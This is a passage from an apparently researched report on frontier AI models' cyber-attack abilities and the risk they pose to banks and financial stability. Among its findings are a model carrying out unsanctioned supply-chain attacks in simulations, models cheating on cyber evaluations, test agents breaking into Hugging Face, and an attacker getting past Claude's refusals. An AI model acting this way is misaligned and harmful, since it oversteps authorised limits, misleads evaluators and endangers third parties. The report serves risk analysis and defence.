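AISI's tasks and ExploitGym both start from known flaws. Anthropic's claim that Mythos finds unknown flaws in large numbers alarmed officials in April. Anthropic has since raised its count from "thousands" to more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in widely used software. It has also said that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it found had no patch. Crisanto and colleagues take these two figures from different Anthropic documents, so the figures can't be combined to conclude that about 9,900 serious flaws remain open.

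As in April, outsiders can examine only the flaws that software makers have already fixed. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of Anthropic's launch partners, reportedly found about 2,000 bugs with the model, some 400 of them high or critical severity. This figure reflects a second organisation's experience, but Anthropic made it public.

Public records indirectly support Anthropic's claim that AI is uncovering many more real flaws, but they cannot confirm the total. Aldasoro and colleagues found that monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. A fix is better evidence than a report, since the maker has accepted that something was wrong, but this count covers bugs of every severity and from every source. They also found that newly published critical vulnerabilities in all software averaged about ten a day from 2022 to 2025 and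 almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026, but they caution that such counts also grow with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. NIST's change to its scoring on 15 April, during the later period, may also have affected which flaws carry a critical score.

Sceptics have argued that Anthropic was exaggerating. One of their arguments, relayed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, is that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks and was released publicly without leading to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but a weaker reason to doubt the flaws it found, since a flaw can be real and serious for months before anyone uses it. OpenAI also kept safeguards on the public model that AISI and Wang and colleagues did not face in their tests.

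### What an attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other leading models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and $50 to $100 with cheap models such as DeepSeek. They assume that an attack uses about 100 million tokens and that the attacker pays current cloud prices. The cost varies with the mix of input and output tokens, because developers charge more for output.

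AISI reported far lower costs, roughly $85 for a 100-million-token run on its ranges with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A likely reason is that an agent sends much of the same text back to the model at every step, and developers usually charge much less for repeated text. If so, the BIS estimate is too high for long automated attacks of this kind.

But both figures are prices per attempt, including attempts that fail. Even the newer Mythos version finished "The Last Ones" in only six of ten attempts, so at BIS prices each complete takeover would cost around $8,000 to $17,000. The difference between the price of an attempt and the price of a takeover is greater for cheap models. DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress on that range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the leaders in 2025, so a $1.19 run may end before the attack is complete. AISI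 stops each attempt at 100 million tokens, which is not always enough to finish, and its testers found that performance was still improving at that limit.

In ExploitGym, writing exploits with GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $35 per flaw on average, including failed attempts. That comes to about $31,000 for all 898 flaws, or roughly $260 per working exploit. These sums are small next to a specialist's wages, which supports the regulators' claim that more criminals could afford capable attacks. But they exclude everything else an attacker needs, such as a way into the network and a means of turning access into money.

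### Models that anyone can download

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long controlled access might keep defenders ahead. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The developer cannot monitor its users or withdraw it, and users can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests.

AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The four-month figure comes from capture-the-flag tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the cyber range results weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

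AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months, counted from the Mythos announcement, would put freely downloadable models of similar skill between August and November 2026. AISI warned against this sort of projection because it based the estimate on open models that matched the leading models from before April, and later open models might not reproduce the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made.

The next test partly supported that caution. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July and planned to make open-weight by the end of that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps,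 compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. This is about the level Opus 4.6 had reached five months earlier, a lag that fits AISI's estimate.

Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 flaws in V8, a browser component. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so on 20 flaws on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. An attacker who downloads such a model could therefore break into some small, weakly defended networks, but would still lack the exploit-writing skill that most concerned officials about Mythos.

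### What the tests leave out

AISI's ranges have no staff watching for intruders and no realistic detection systems, and models aren't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The ranges also contain fewer machines, users and files than a real corporate network. Crisanto and colleagues take this list from Folkerts and colleagues (2026), AISI's research paper on the ranges. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network, and AISI built the ranges so that a route to the end exists. A real network may have no such route, or someone may notice the intruder before the intruder finds it.

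These omissions matter especially for banks, which spend heavily on monitoring and split their networks into separate zones. Banks also run old core systems and specialised payment software that the ranges lack. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it has network access. This is more relevant to a small lender or a neglected part of a large bank's network than to a well-guarded payment system.

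Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. AISI limits the number of tokens and uses simple software around the model, but a determined attacker could use more tokens, build better tools, and step in when the model gets stuck. AISI's ranges measure what a model does alone, while the more likely threat may be a moderately skilled criminal using a strong model.

Cheating can also inflate the scores, because a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Wang and colleagues added their second agent to review each attempt because of this problem.

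In April and May AISI, whose figures regulators quote, announced plans to build ranges with active defences. Its blog listed no results from such ranges through October 2026, so AISI had still not published a direct test of whether a model can get past people and systems that are trying to stop it. That is the question that matters most to large banks.

### GPT-6 Astra and the reports of autumn 2026

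GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, is stronger than any model that prompted the regulators' spring and summer warnings. Irregular, a security company, tested it in cooperation with OpenAI and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular's FrontierCyber test suite uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, so the model may have to discover a new vulnerability to succeed. This removes one of the artificial advantages models have in AISI's ranges.

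Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. It found several zero-days, including one in a widely used open-source database system that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Businesses commonly use databases of this kind, so the flaw is closer to what a bank would worry about than a weakness planted in a test network.

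Irregular groups the challenges by expected difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of the few in the top category, which Irregular calls elite. Irregular also tested evasion, a skill largely missing from AISI's ranges. Astra scored 52%, compared with 51% for its predecessor. If that result holds more generally, models are improving faster at breaking in than at staying hidden, and bank spending on detection remains worthwhile.

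Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. After its own investigation, OpenAI reported that Astra had built a complete attack on a web browser, including an escape from the sandbox that normally contains such attacks, and had chained flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. It therefore placed the model at the critical level, which obliges the company to add safeguards before release. The findings may differ because the targets did, since Irregular ran its browser test with the sandbox disabled, or because the two companies use the word "hardened" differently. Until outsiders can repeat OpenAI's experiments, the claim that a model can defeat strong defences rests on the developer's word, much as the Mythos claims did in April.

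AISI's own report on Astra, published on 28 September, examined a different risk, that of a model acting without instructions. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise a software component to reach the people who use it, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes the finding as especially relevant to maintainers of open-source software, which banks also depend on. The same article describes another simulation, in which Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misconduct across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's behaviour may therefore depend heavily on the setting, and a bank that gives such a model wide access to its systems for defensive work cannot assume that good conduct in one test will carry over.

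## Do real attacks bear out the warnings?

Evidence from outside the laboratory supports only part of regulators' warnings about frontier AI. Software makers have published and fixed serious flaws at a much higher rate since April 2026, and both criminals and spies have used AI in real intrusions. But the most detailed data on how intruders get in end in October 2025, more than five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Most attackers investigators have studied used AI to do familiar things faster.

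### Flaws and fixes

The number of critical flaws published each day was rising before Mythos existed. Aldasoro and colleagues found an increase from about seven a day in 2018–21 to ten in 2022–25, before the recent jump to almost 20. They suggest that AI coding tools may have contributed to both increases. The first came after OpenAI let programmers connect their software to its GPT models in mid-2020 and GitHub released Copilot, an assistant that writes code, in June 2021. But the rate then stayed roughly level for four years while coding models improved a great deal, which suggests that better models don't always lead to more published flaws.

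The jump in April 2026 coincides more closely with the arrival of new models, but the data for it cover only seven weeks, a short period to compare with four-year averages. The figures also count discoveries rather than attacks, and successful defence would at first produce a surge in published flaws. The surge still means more work for banks, because every published flaw in a program a bank runs opens a new remediation window.

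Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the sixfold rise in monthly Firefox fixes will last. If the new models are finding a backlog of old bugs, the number should fall once Mozilla has fixed them, and banks will face only a temporary surge in updates. If each new model finds bugs that its predecessor missed, banks will keep receiving updates at the higher rate.

Figures for financial firms alone are scarcer and less alarming. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that Synack, which sells security testing, found 3,215 vulnerabilities at its financial customers in 2025, 6% fewer than in 2024. The share that Synack rated high or critical rose from 28.6% to 31.4%. These percentages imply that the number of such vulnerabilities hardly changed, from about 980 in 2024 to about 1,010 in 2025.

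### How intruders get in

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers a much larger set of real intrusions, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers, gave the American telecoms company their records. In 31% of the breaches, the intruder first got in by exploiting a vulnerability, which was the most common route for the first time.

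| Measure | Previous year | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability | 20% | 31% |
| Breaches that began with abused credentials, such as stolen passwords | 22% | 13% |
| Listed vulnerabilities that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number of listed vulnerabilities per organisation | 11 | 16 |

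Crisanto and colleagues cite several of these figures as signs of the danger from frontier AI, but the figures need careful reading. Part of the fall in credential abuse comes from Verizon's decision to count pretexting separately. In pretexting, a criminal invents a story, often over the phone, to talk someone into granting access. Under the old method, credential abuse's share would have been 16%. The figures also count each breach by its first step. If an intruder enters through a flawed web server and then uses an administrator's stolen password, the breach counts as exploitation, although both methods were necessary. Credential abuse appears at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other method Verizon tracked in this way.

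The rise in exploitation may also reflect changes in the data Verizon collected. It added contributors and gathered more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, in which one flaw can lead to many breaches. In late summer 2025, for example, a ransomware gang used a single zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package of business software, to compromise more than 100 organisations.

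Attackers' entry routes are more evenly split in finance. Among the sector's 1,300 confirmed breaches, 22% began with an exploited vulnerability, 20% with phishing and 15% with credential abuse. The difference between the first two is too small to rank them with confidence. Faster patching alone would leave most of these routes open.

The patching figures in the table cover flaws on a list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA adds a flaw when there is evidence that attackers have used it, whatever its severity score, so these are the flaws organisations have the strongest reason to fix. Organisations fully fixed a smaller share of them in 2025, but they also had more to fix. In a separate set of scanning records, the number of instances of listed flaws found on machines rose from about 296 million in 2024 to 527 million in 2025. Organisations patched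 about 64 million of these instances before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than a year earlier.

CPO Magazine reported that Verizon's researchers attributed the rise in exploitation more to patching backlogs than to AI. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR*, Verizon has also said that AI is shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, in some cases from months to hours. Both can be true, since a few very fast exploits do not explain an eleven-point rise across thousands of breaches.

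Verizon found little change in how much firms patch in the first week. In each of the four years it compared, 60% to 70% of instances of listed flaws were still open seven days after a scanner detected them, despite new tools and pressure from regulators. If attackers need only hours to write an exploit, a firm that patches as fast as its peers will still have many flaws open when the exploit is ready. Attackers can't reach every open instance, but a firm has to know which ones they can reach.

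Yet attackers still rely heavily on old flaws. Of the listed flaws with detectable attacks in the past year, nearly half came under attack almost every day, and 80% of those had been public since before 2024. A firm did not need to patch within hours to be safe from these older flaws. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) reports that attackers used 29% of the flaws listed in 2025 before anyone had disclosed them. Fast patching does not protect against such attacks.

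### How fast intruders move

Crisanto and colleagues also quote the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89% in 2025. It also reported that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from their point of entry to other systems. That was a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes the year before.

These figures come from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against the attacks it counts. The 89% depends on which attacks it labels as AI-enabled, and those labels are hard to judge from outside because, as Aldasoro and colleagues note, attackers do not report which tools they used. The time measure is more reliable, since a security company can see when an intruder moves, but it does not show why intruders moved faster.

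One reason attacks have become faster has little to do with AI. Criminal groups increasingly specialise, so one group breaks in and another carries out the ransomware attack. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the median time for handing over access between such groups at more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools as it breaks in, so the second can start at once. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026), also a vendor's account, describes AI as removing friction for attackers, not as an "easy button". It reports that attackers begin scanning for a newly announced flaw within 15 minutes. Scanning only shows them where the flaw is, and they still need a working exploit.

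CrowdStrike has gone further and predicted that people will find more vulnerabilities in the next six months than in the past 30 years. That would require 60 times the average rate over those 30 years. The doubling in published critical flaws is far smaller, although many of the flaws that AI has found are not yet public.

However, security companies do not gain from every kind of alarm. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the shares of several fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos. Many observers took this to mean that investors expected AI to make existing security products obsolete.

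### What attackers ask AI to do

AI developers can see what an attacker typed, which breach investigators usually cannot. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE.

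The most common use was preparing for attacks. Of the 832 account holders, 560 used Claude to develop malware, and only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the person's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second.

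Anthropic reads this as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. The figures also cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and that had enough recorded detail to classify. The score does not estimate whether an attack would succeed.

In data on 793 such attackers that Verizon worked on with Anthropic, fewer than 1% fell into the high or critical risk categories, so the increase consists almost entirely of people moving from low risk to medium. Crisanto and colleagues describe the group that grew as "medium- or high-risk", which is accurate but could suggest that many of them were high-risk.

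Verizon also checked whether AI was helping attackers use unusual techniques. For each technique attackers had sought help with, it counted the known malicious programs that already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI mainly helps attackers automate methods that defenders already know how to detect, but warned that this conclusion could be out of date by publication.

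Verizon's phishing data help test the warnings of 2024 and 2025. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, yet the share of real breaches that began with phishing has barely moved in several years. AI may have produced more and better-written messages without making them more successful against organisations. It may have helped criminals defraud individuals, which Verizon does not measure.

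Exploiting vulnerabilities made up another 32% of the AI-assisted entry techniques. This is closer to what regulators fear, and Verizon found it concerning because exploitation is also rising in real breaches. The overlap does not establish that AI caused the rise. Anthropic also cannot observe attackers who use other companies' models or run an open-weight model on their own machines, and careful attackers have good reason to do so.

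More advanced uses appear to be spreading. Verizon's chronology of the year ends with the December 2025 discovery of VoidLink, a malware framework that an AI agent wrote in six days. According to jcmunera, Verizon called it "a point of no return for automated threat development." That claim is much stronger than Verizon's own statistics support, but those statistics describe the typical attacker, and VoidLink is an early example of what a less typical one can produce.

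### Two campaigns

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on targets around the world. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the agent executed commands, exploited vulnerabilities, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, while humans stepped in only at a few key moments. Guru and colleagues write that the group compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries.

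This campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, but the group used only 30 techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk attackers in the study. It also relied on existing open-source tools that security testers use. It stood out because the agent linked the stages of the attack and decided what to do next. The campaign is therefore good evidence for the regulators' claim that AI can carry out long attacks with little supervision, but much weaker evidence that attackers are using AI to find unknown flaws. The group used a publicly available model, months before Mythos. The account of how the campaign worked is Anthropic's own.

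The other well-documented case began in late December 2025. Gambit Security, an Israeli security company, reported that a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies over about seven weeks and took more than 150 gigabytes of data, using Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* dates Gambit's full report to 10 April 2026. Gambit had delayed it to give those affected more time to respond.

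According to Crisanto and colleagues' summary of the case, AI helped the attacker turn raw information about hundreds of servers into a list of promising targets, and adapt exploits to unfamiliar systems in hours instead of days or weeks. One person did what would normally take a team of analysts. But that person directed the campaign throughout and compromised several victims manually. Claude refused some requests and asked for proof of authorisation, though the attacker found ways around this. Patching, changing passwords and dividing the network into separate zones could have addressed many of the weaknesses.

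In the same paper, Crisanto and colleagues write that "more broadly" Claude Code executed an estimated 75% of the "remote hack activity", which could be read as three-quarters of all remote hacking. The figure comes from Gambit, and TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in a significant evolution in offensive capability* makes clear that it refers only to the Mexican campaign. It measures how much of one attacker's remote activity ran through one tool, so it doesn't show how common such attacks are.

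SC Media reported that Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute both dismissed the claim of a breach. Gambit estimated that the data relate to up to 195 million individuals, which is more than the population of Mexico, so the figure probably counts records more than living people. Even if the attacker stole much less than Gambit believes, the description of how one person carried out the attack would still be relevant to banks, which hold similar data and often have similarly old systems.

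In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with relaxed safeguards broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Crisanto and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that abilities seen in controlled tests can carry over to the real world.

### Has AI been used against a bank?

Of these cases, the Mexican campaign comes closest to involving a bank, based on an early account. *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) reported that the victims were ten government agencies and one unnamed financial institution. *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools*, from Thailand's government cyber-response team, ThaiCERT, counts the financial institution as one of the ten agencies. If that is right, it may have been a public body rather than a commercial bank. Gambit's full report in April put the number of government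 victims at nine.

This is too little to count as a confirmed AI-enabled attack on a bank. Aldasoro and colleagues, who see finance as an obvious concern, cite no such attack either, and Crisanto and colleagues' paper on the financial sector takes its case study from Mexico's government. The regulators' warnings about banks therefore rest on test results and on attacks against other kinds of organisation.

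Banks may still have suffered AI-assisted attacks. A breached bank may never learn whether the intruder used AI, and it has little reason to publish the details if it does. The 1,300 financial breaches Verizon counted could include many in which AI wrote the phishing message or part of the malware.

### The case that the warnings are exaggerated

Scepticism appeared within a week of the Mythos announcement. In American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*, Alex Stamos of the AI safety start-up Corridor called Anthropic's alarming presentation a "marketing schtick", and the technology investor Ramez Naam described Mythos as a "relatively normal" release that was not "bending the curve." Naam's claim is easier to test, and AISI's May results count against it, since Mythos and GPT-5.5 both beat the earlier trend.

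Stamos's suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic sells AI models and gains when people believe they are uniquely powerful. Crisanto and colleagues relay a count in which Anthropic reportedly used the word "risk" 336 times and "vulnerability" 128 times in 2026, compared with 30 and 10 times for OpenAI. The count means little unless we know how much text each company published. A company that writes about software flaws will also use the word "vulnerability" more often.

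Alarm can hurt Anthropic too. In June the US government, citing national security, ordered the company to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month, as Kutler and Weldon recount. A company that only wanted publicity would hardly have chosen this result. But Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public on 9 June, two months after calling such abilities too dangerous for general release. It justified the release by saying it had added safeguards. Sceptics can reasonably ask whether the danger was as great as the company had said, or whether the safeguards are as good as it says.

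Anthropic's interest is a good reason to be cautious about its unverified total of serious vulnerabilities, but not about the flaws that other companies have accepted and patched. Thomas Vartanian, head of the Financial Technology & Cybersecurity Center, told Kutler and Weldon that every new technology product comes with hype, but that Mythos appeared to be "much more than a brilliant marketing strategy."

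Another objection is that the flaws are real but Mythos was not needed to find them. Aisle, a security company, gave small, cheap open-weight models the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, and found that they "recovered much of the same analysis." Stanislav Fort, its founder, argued that the system around a model matters more than the model. But Aisle already knew which flaws to look at. Recognising a flaw in a place someone has pointed out is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, and easier still than writing a working exploit. If Aisle is right, the outlook for banks is worse, because criminals could do much of this work with free models.

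Sceptics have a stronger case when they point out that weak authentication and known, unpatched flaws still cause most of the damage. Crisanto and colleagues report that experts hold this view, and Verizon's data on old flaws and stolen credentials support it. The Mexican case fits as well. This is a strong argument against the idea that AI has already transformed cybercrime, but it is less useful for predicting future attacks because nearly all the data predate the models in question.

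It also conflicts with the regulators' advice less than it first appears to. A flaw that a firm has known about for six weeks and not fixed is the kind that a model can help someone exploit. Mark McCreary, who is responsible for AI and information security at the law firm Fox Rothschild, told Kutler and Weldon that the fundamentals of good cybersecurity have not changed, but the consequences of ignoring them have.

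Some experts stress that finding a flaw is only an early step in an attack. Anthropic's data on banned accounts support them for now, since very few of those attackers used AI to move around inside a network. Aldasoro and colleagues reply that the later steps suit AI better than people assume, because each one produces logs, error messages and other output that a model can read, and the attacker learns at once whether the last attempt worked. Few other complicated tasks give such quick feedback. In the 2025 espionage campaign, an agent did work through those later stages, but that is only one campaign, and it was state-sponsored.

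Perhaps the most hopeful argument is that defenders have the same tools as attackers, and had some of them first. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, saw Mythos as an opportunity to fix many of the internet's hidden bugs, though he expected the time for finding and repairing flaws to shrink to hours or less. Jake Scheetz of the security company NetSPI called it a "rare example" of an ability reaching defenders well before attackers. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, it used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

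However, Aldasoro and colleagues argue that AI can favour attackers even if both sides adopt it at the same speed, because an attacker needs only one way in and AI makes the search for it cheaper. Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. Allison Sagraves, formerly chief data officer of the American bank M&T, told Kutler and Weldon that most institutions have no system for handling thousands of serious flaws, no way to sort them at that volume and nobody clearly responsible for how quickly each one is fixed.

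## How could AI-enabled attacks threaten financial stability?

Cyber attacks on individual banks are common, and so far the rest of the financial system has absorbed them. Three documents from the summer of 2026 make the fullest case that frontier AI could change this: the ESRB's report, the BIS bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues, and the International Monetary Fund staff note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026). In the IMF note, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues argue that the danger comes mainly from familiar attacks happening faster, more often and against many firms at once, rather than from new kinds of attack.

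The ESRB gives the most detailed account of how AI-enabled attacks could threaten financial stability, starting with a bank's patching team and ending with depositors moving their money. Some evidence supports the early steps, but the later ones are mostly reasoning.

### Less time to repair each flaw

A bank's patching routine works only if attackers are slow to exploit new vulnerabilities. The ESRB uses the term "time buffers" for the usual delays between a vulnerability's private disclosure and the writing of an exploit. It says frontier models can reportedly shorten this process to well under a day, and that an exploit could go from first use to widespread automated use in hours instead of weeks.

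Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so when defenders use AI to repair thousands of flaws, each patch they release endangers every firm that has not yet installed it. Holding patches back would not help, since anyone else with a capable model might find the same flaws.

The ExploitGym results support part of this step, but only for a minority of flaws and with standard defences switched off. The ESRB also writes that current models can consistently work backwards from a patch very quickly, but it gives no test results to support this.

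Adrian and colleagues plot the average time between a flaw's publication and its first confirmed exploitation in real attacks, for each year since 2018. The time has fallen sharply, and attackers now exploit a larger share of these flaws on or before the day of publication. This trend began years before Mythos. If the chart groups flaws by year of publication, the recent averages are bound to look short, because attackers have not yet had years to exploit flaws published in 2026.

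### More flaws than a team can handle

Faster discovery also means more flaws to fix. In a hypothetical example, a bank's security team can fix 1.5 serious flaws a day. If one new flaw arrives each day, the team keeps up. If two arrive each day, the backlog grows by half a flaw a day and reaches 45 after 90 days. A flaw that joins the back of the queue then waits 30 days to be fixed. If arrivals fall back to one a day, the team needs another 90 days to clear the backlog.

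The number of critical flaws published each day has roughly doubled recently, but the increase does not harm every bank equally. A team that can fix three a day would still have no backlog. The damage starts when flaws arrive faster than a bank can fix them, so a bank that kept up comfortably last year may have little warning before it falls behind.

In practice, banks rank flaws by urgency instead of fixing them in order of arrival, which works as long as few are urgent. The ESRB points out that each flaw must be assessed individually for both the danger it poses to the bank's systems and the risk of repairing it. These assessments take time and can themselves become a bottleneck. A bank with too many urgent flaws must also choose more often between patching quickly and testing carefully, and it leaves less urgent flaws open for longer.

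The same overload could affect the staff who respond to intrusions. If they investigate every alarm by hand, intruders have more time inside the bank's systems. If software automatically shuts down anything suspicious, a false alarm could interrupt a critical service.

Verizon's patching figures show backlogs and many teams already near their limit, but they predate Mythos, so they cannot show what AI has added. AI could also increase a team's capacity. Adrian and colleagues expect it to help sort alerts and find weaknesses in code before attackers do. It helps less with steps that need a human decision or a scheduled outage, which are often the slow ones in a bank.

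### Repairs that cause outages

A bank can also harm itself by rushing software patches. Even if each update is as safe as before, doubling the number of updates will roughly double the number of failures, and shorter testing will cause more. The Bank of England warned in July 2026 that more frequent software updates could raise the risk of operational disruption, according to Eastern Eye's *Bank of England warns AI is making the financial system more vulnerable*.

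The ESRB's precedent is the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update to the company's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. No attacker was involved. The ESRB describes it as the largest operational incident in history and cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. The case shows that one bad update to widely used software can stop many firms on the same morning. It is not evidence that banks cause outages when they rush, because the supplier sent out the faulty update. Despite its scale, the failure did not become a financial crisis.

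Adrian and colleagues cite two payment-system failures as evidence that an operational problem can spread into core markets. In February 2025 an outage hit TARGET, the system through which euro-area banks settle large payments, and in 2023 a technical fault affected the Bank of England's equivalent, which settles the UK's high-value CHAPS payments. Neither was an attack, and the operators got both systems running again, but an attacker who still had access might keep disrupting them.

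### Why shared suppliers matter

Slow patching and outages could hurt many banks without threatening the system as a whole if the problems occur at different times. The ESRB distinguishes *systematic* risk, when attackers hit many institutions independently, from *systemic* risk, when the combined harm impairs the financial system's ability to function. Shared technology is the main link between the two.

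Sharing a supplier can make simultaneous outages much more likely without changing any one bank's risk. Suppose 100 banks each have a 1% chance in a given year of an outage that stops their services. If the outages are independent, one bank has an outage in an average year, and the odds of ten or more in the same year are below one in ten million. Now suppose the whole 1% comes from one supplier that every bank uses. The average is still one outage a year, but all 100 banks go down together about once a century. The chance of ten or more outages in the same year rises to 1%, more than 100,000 times higher.

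A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would find the same 1% risk at each in both cases. Real banks fall between the two, since some of their risks are not shared and some banks have backups for a failed supplier. Even if shared risk made up only a tenth of each bank's risk, the chance of ten or more failing together would still be about one in 1,000.

Adrian and colleagues distinguish two forms of sharing that this example combines. When many banks run the same software, an attacker still has to break into each one, and each can protect itself by patching. When many banks depend on the same provider, such as a cloud company, a single intrusion can affect them all, and only the provider can repair the damage. AI matters most for shared software because it could let an attacker exploit one flaw at many banks before they have installed the patch. Hitting dozens of banks within days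 used to require a large team.

The illustration treats the supplier's failure as an accident. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in their own names, consider deliberate attacks in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Their mathematical model covers AI agents that all run on the same AI model. If the attacker's gain grows with the number of users while the cost of the attack stays the same, each new user makes the shared system a more attractive target, so the shared risk grows as more firms join. Their numbers are illustrative, and they say the main open problem is fitting the mathematical model to real data.

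Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, estimated the damage from attacks on AI suppliers by simulating 60 suppliers and 220 banks. When an attacker compromised one of the most critical suppliers, an average of 128 banks suffered significant disruption at the peak, and about eight defaulted. When the attacker compromised ten randomly chosen minor suppliers instead, about 27 banks suffered disruption and losses were close to zero. Doubling the time suppliers took to patch raised the number of disrupted banks by about a fifth and average losses by 45%. Losses rose more because trouble at the largest banks spread to the banks that had lent to them.

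The direction of these results is more useful than their size. Leytes, who works for the financial-crime software company NICE Actimize, used synthetic data and warns against reading any figure as a forecast. The simulation assumes that a compromised supplier can infect any other supplier that serves the same bank, with a 10% chance at each step. The average supplier shares banks with about 41 others, so a single infection almost always becomes an epidemic. Real suppliers that share a bank often have no technical connection.

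Suppliers are a common source of cyber incidents at euro-area banks, though not yet of attacks that spread. About a third of banks' major cyber incidents between early 2025 and September 2026 came from outside suppliers, according to Income Magazine's *BCE*, a Romanian article relaying a Reuters report on the ECB's November 2026 financial stability review. The ECB also saw a benefit in outsourcing, because large suppliers often have early access to the strongest AI models and the expertise to use them, so they may protect a bank's systems better than the bank could. Moving to such a supplier can make outages less likely at each bank but much larger when they do occur.

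In his August letter to G20 finance ministers, Bailey also asked firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies," as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. A bank that plans only for its own failure would be unprepared for this, because its usual fallback may depend on the same supplier.

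### Who gains, and who pays for defence

All of these steps depend on AI helping attackers more than defenders, at least for a while. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute this advantage to the fact that an attacker needs to find only one way in. They add that defenders may have to spend more on computing power to detect and respond to a larger number of cheap attacks.

Besides the need to test changes, the ESRB lists other practical constraints that banks face and attackers do not. Banks depend on suppliers that may be slow to adopt AI, on volunteers who cannot update open-source code as fast as models find faults in it, and on old systems designed with little thought for security. Small institutions are affected most, because the cost of security tools, specialists and dealing with regulators does not fall in proportion to a bank's size.

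Attackers' advantage may not last. The ESRB expects AI to help defence more than attack in the long run, as it believes earlier technologies did. Aldasoro and colleagues are less certain, and think the outcome depends on who gets the best tools, who can afford the computing power to run them and what each side stands to gain.

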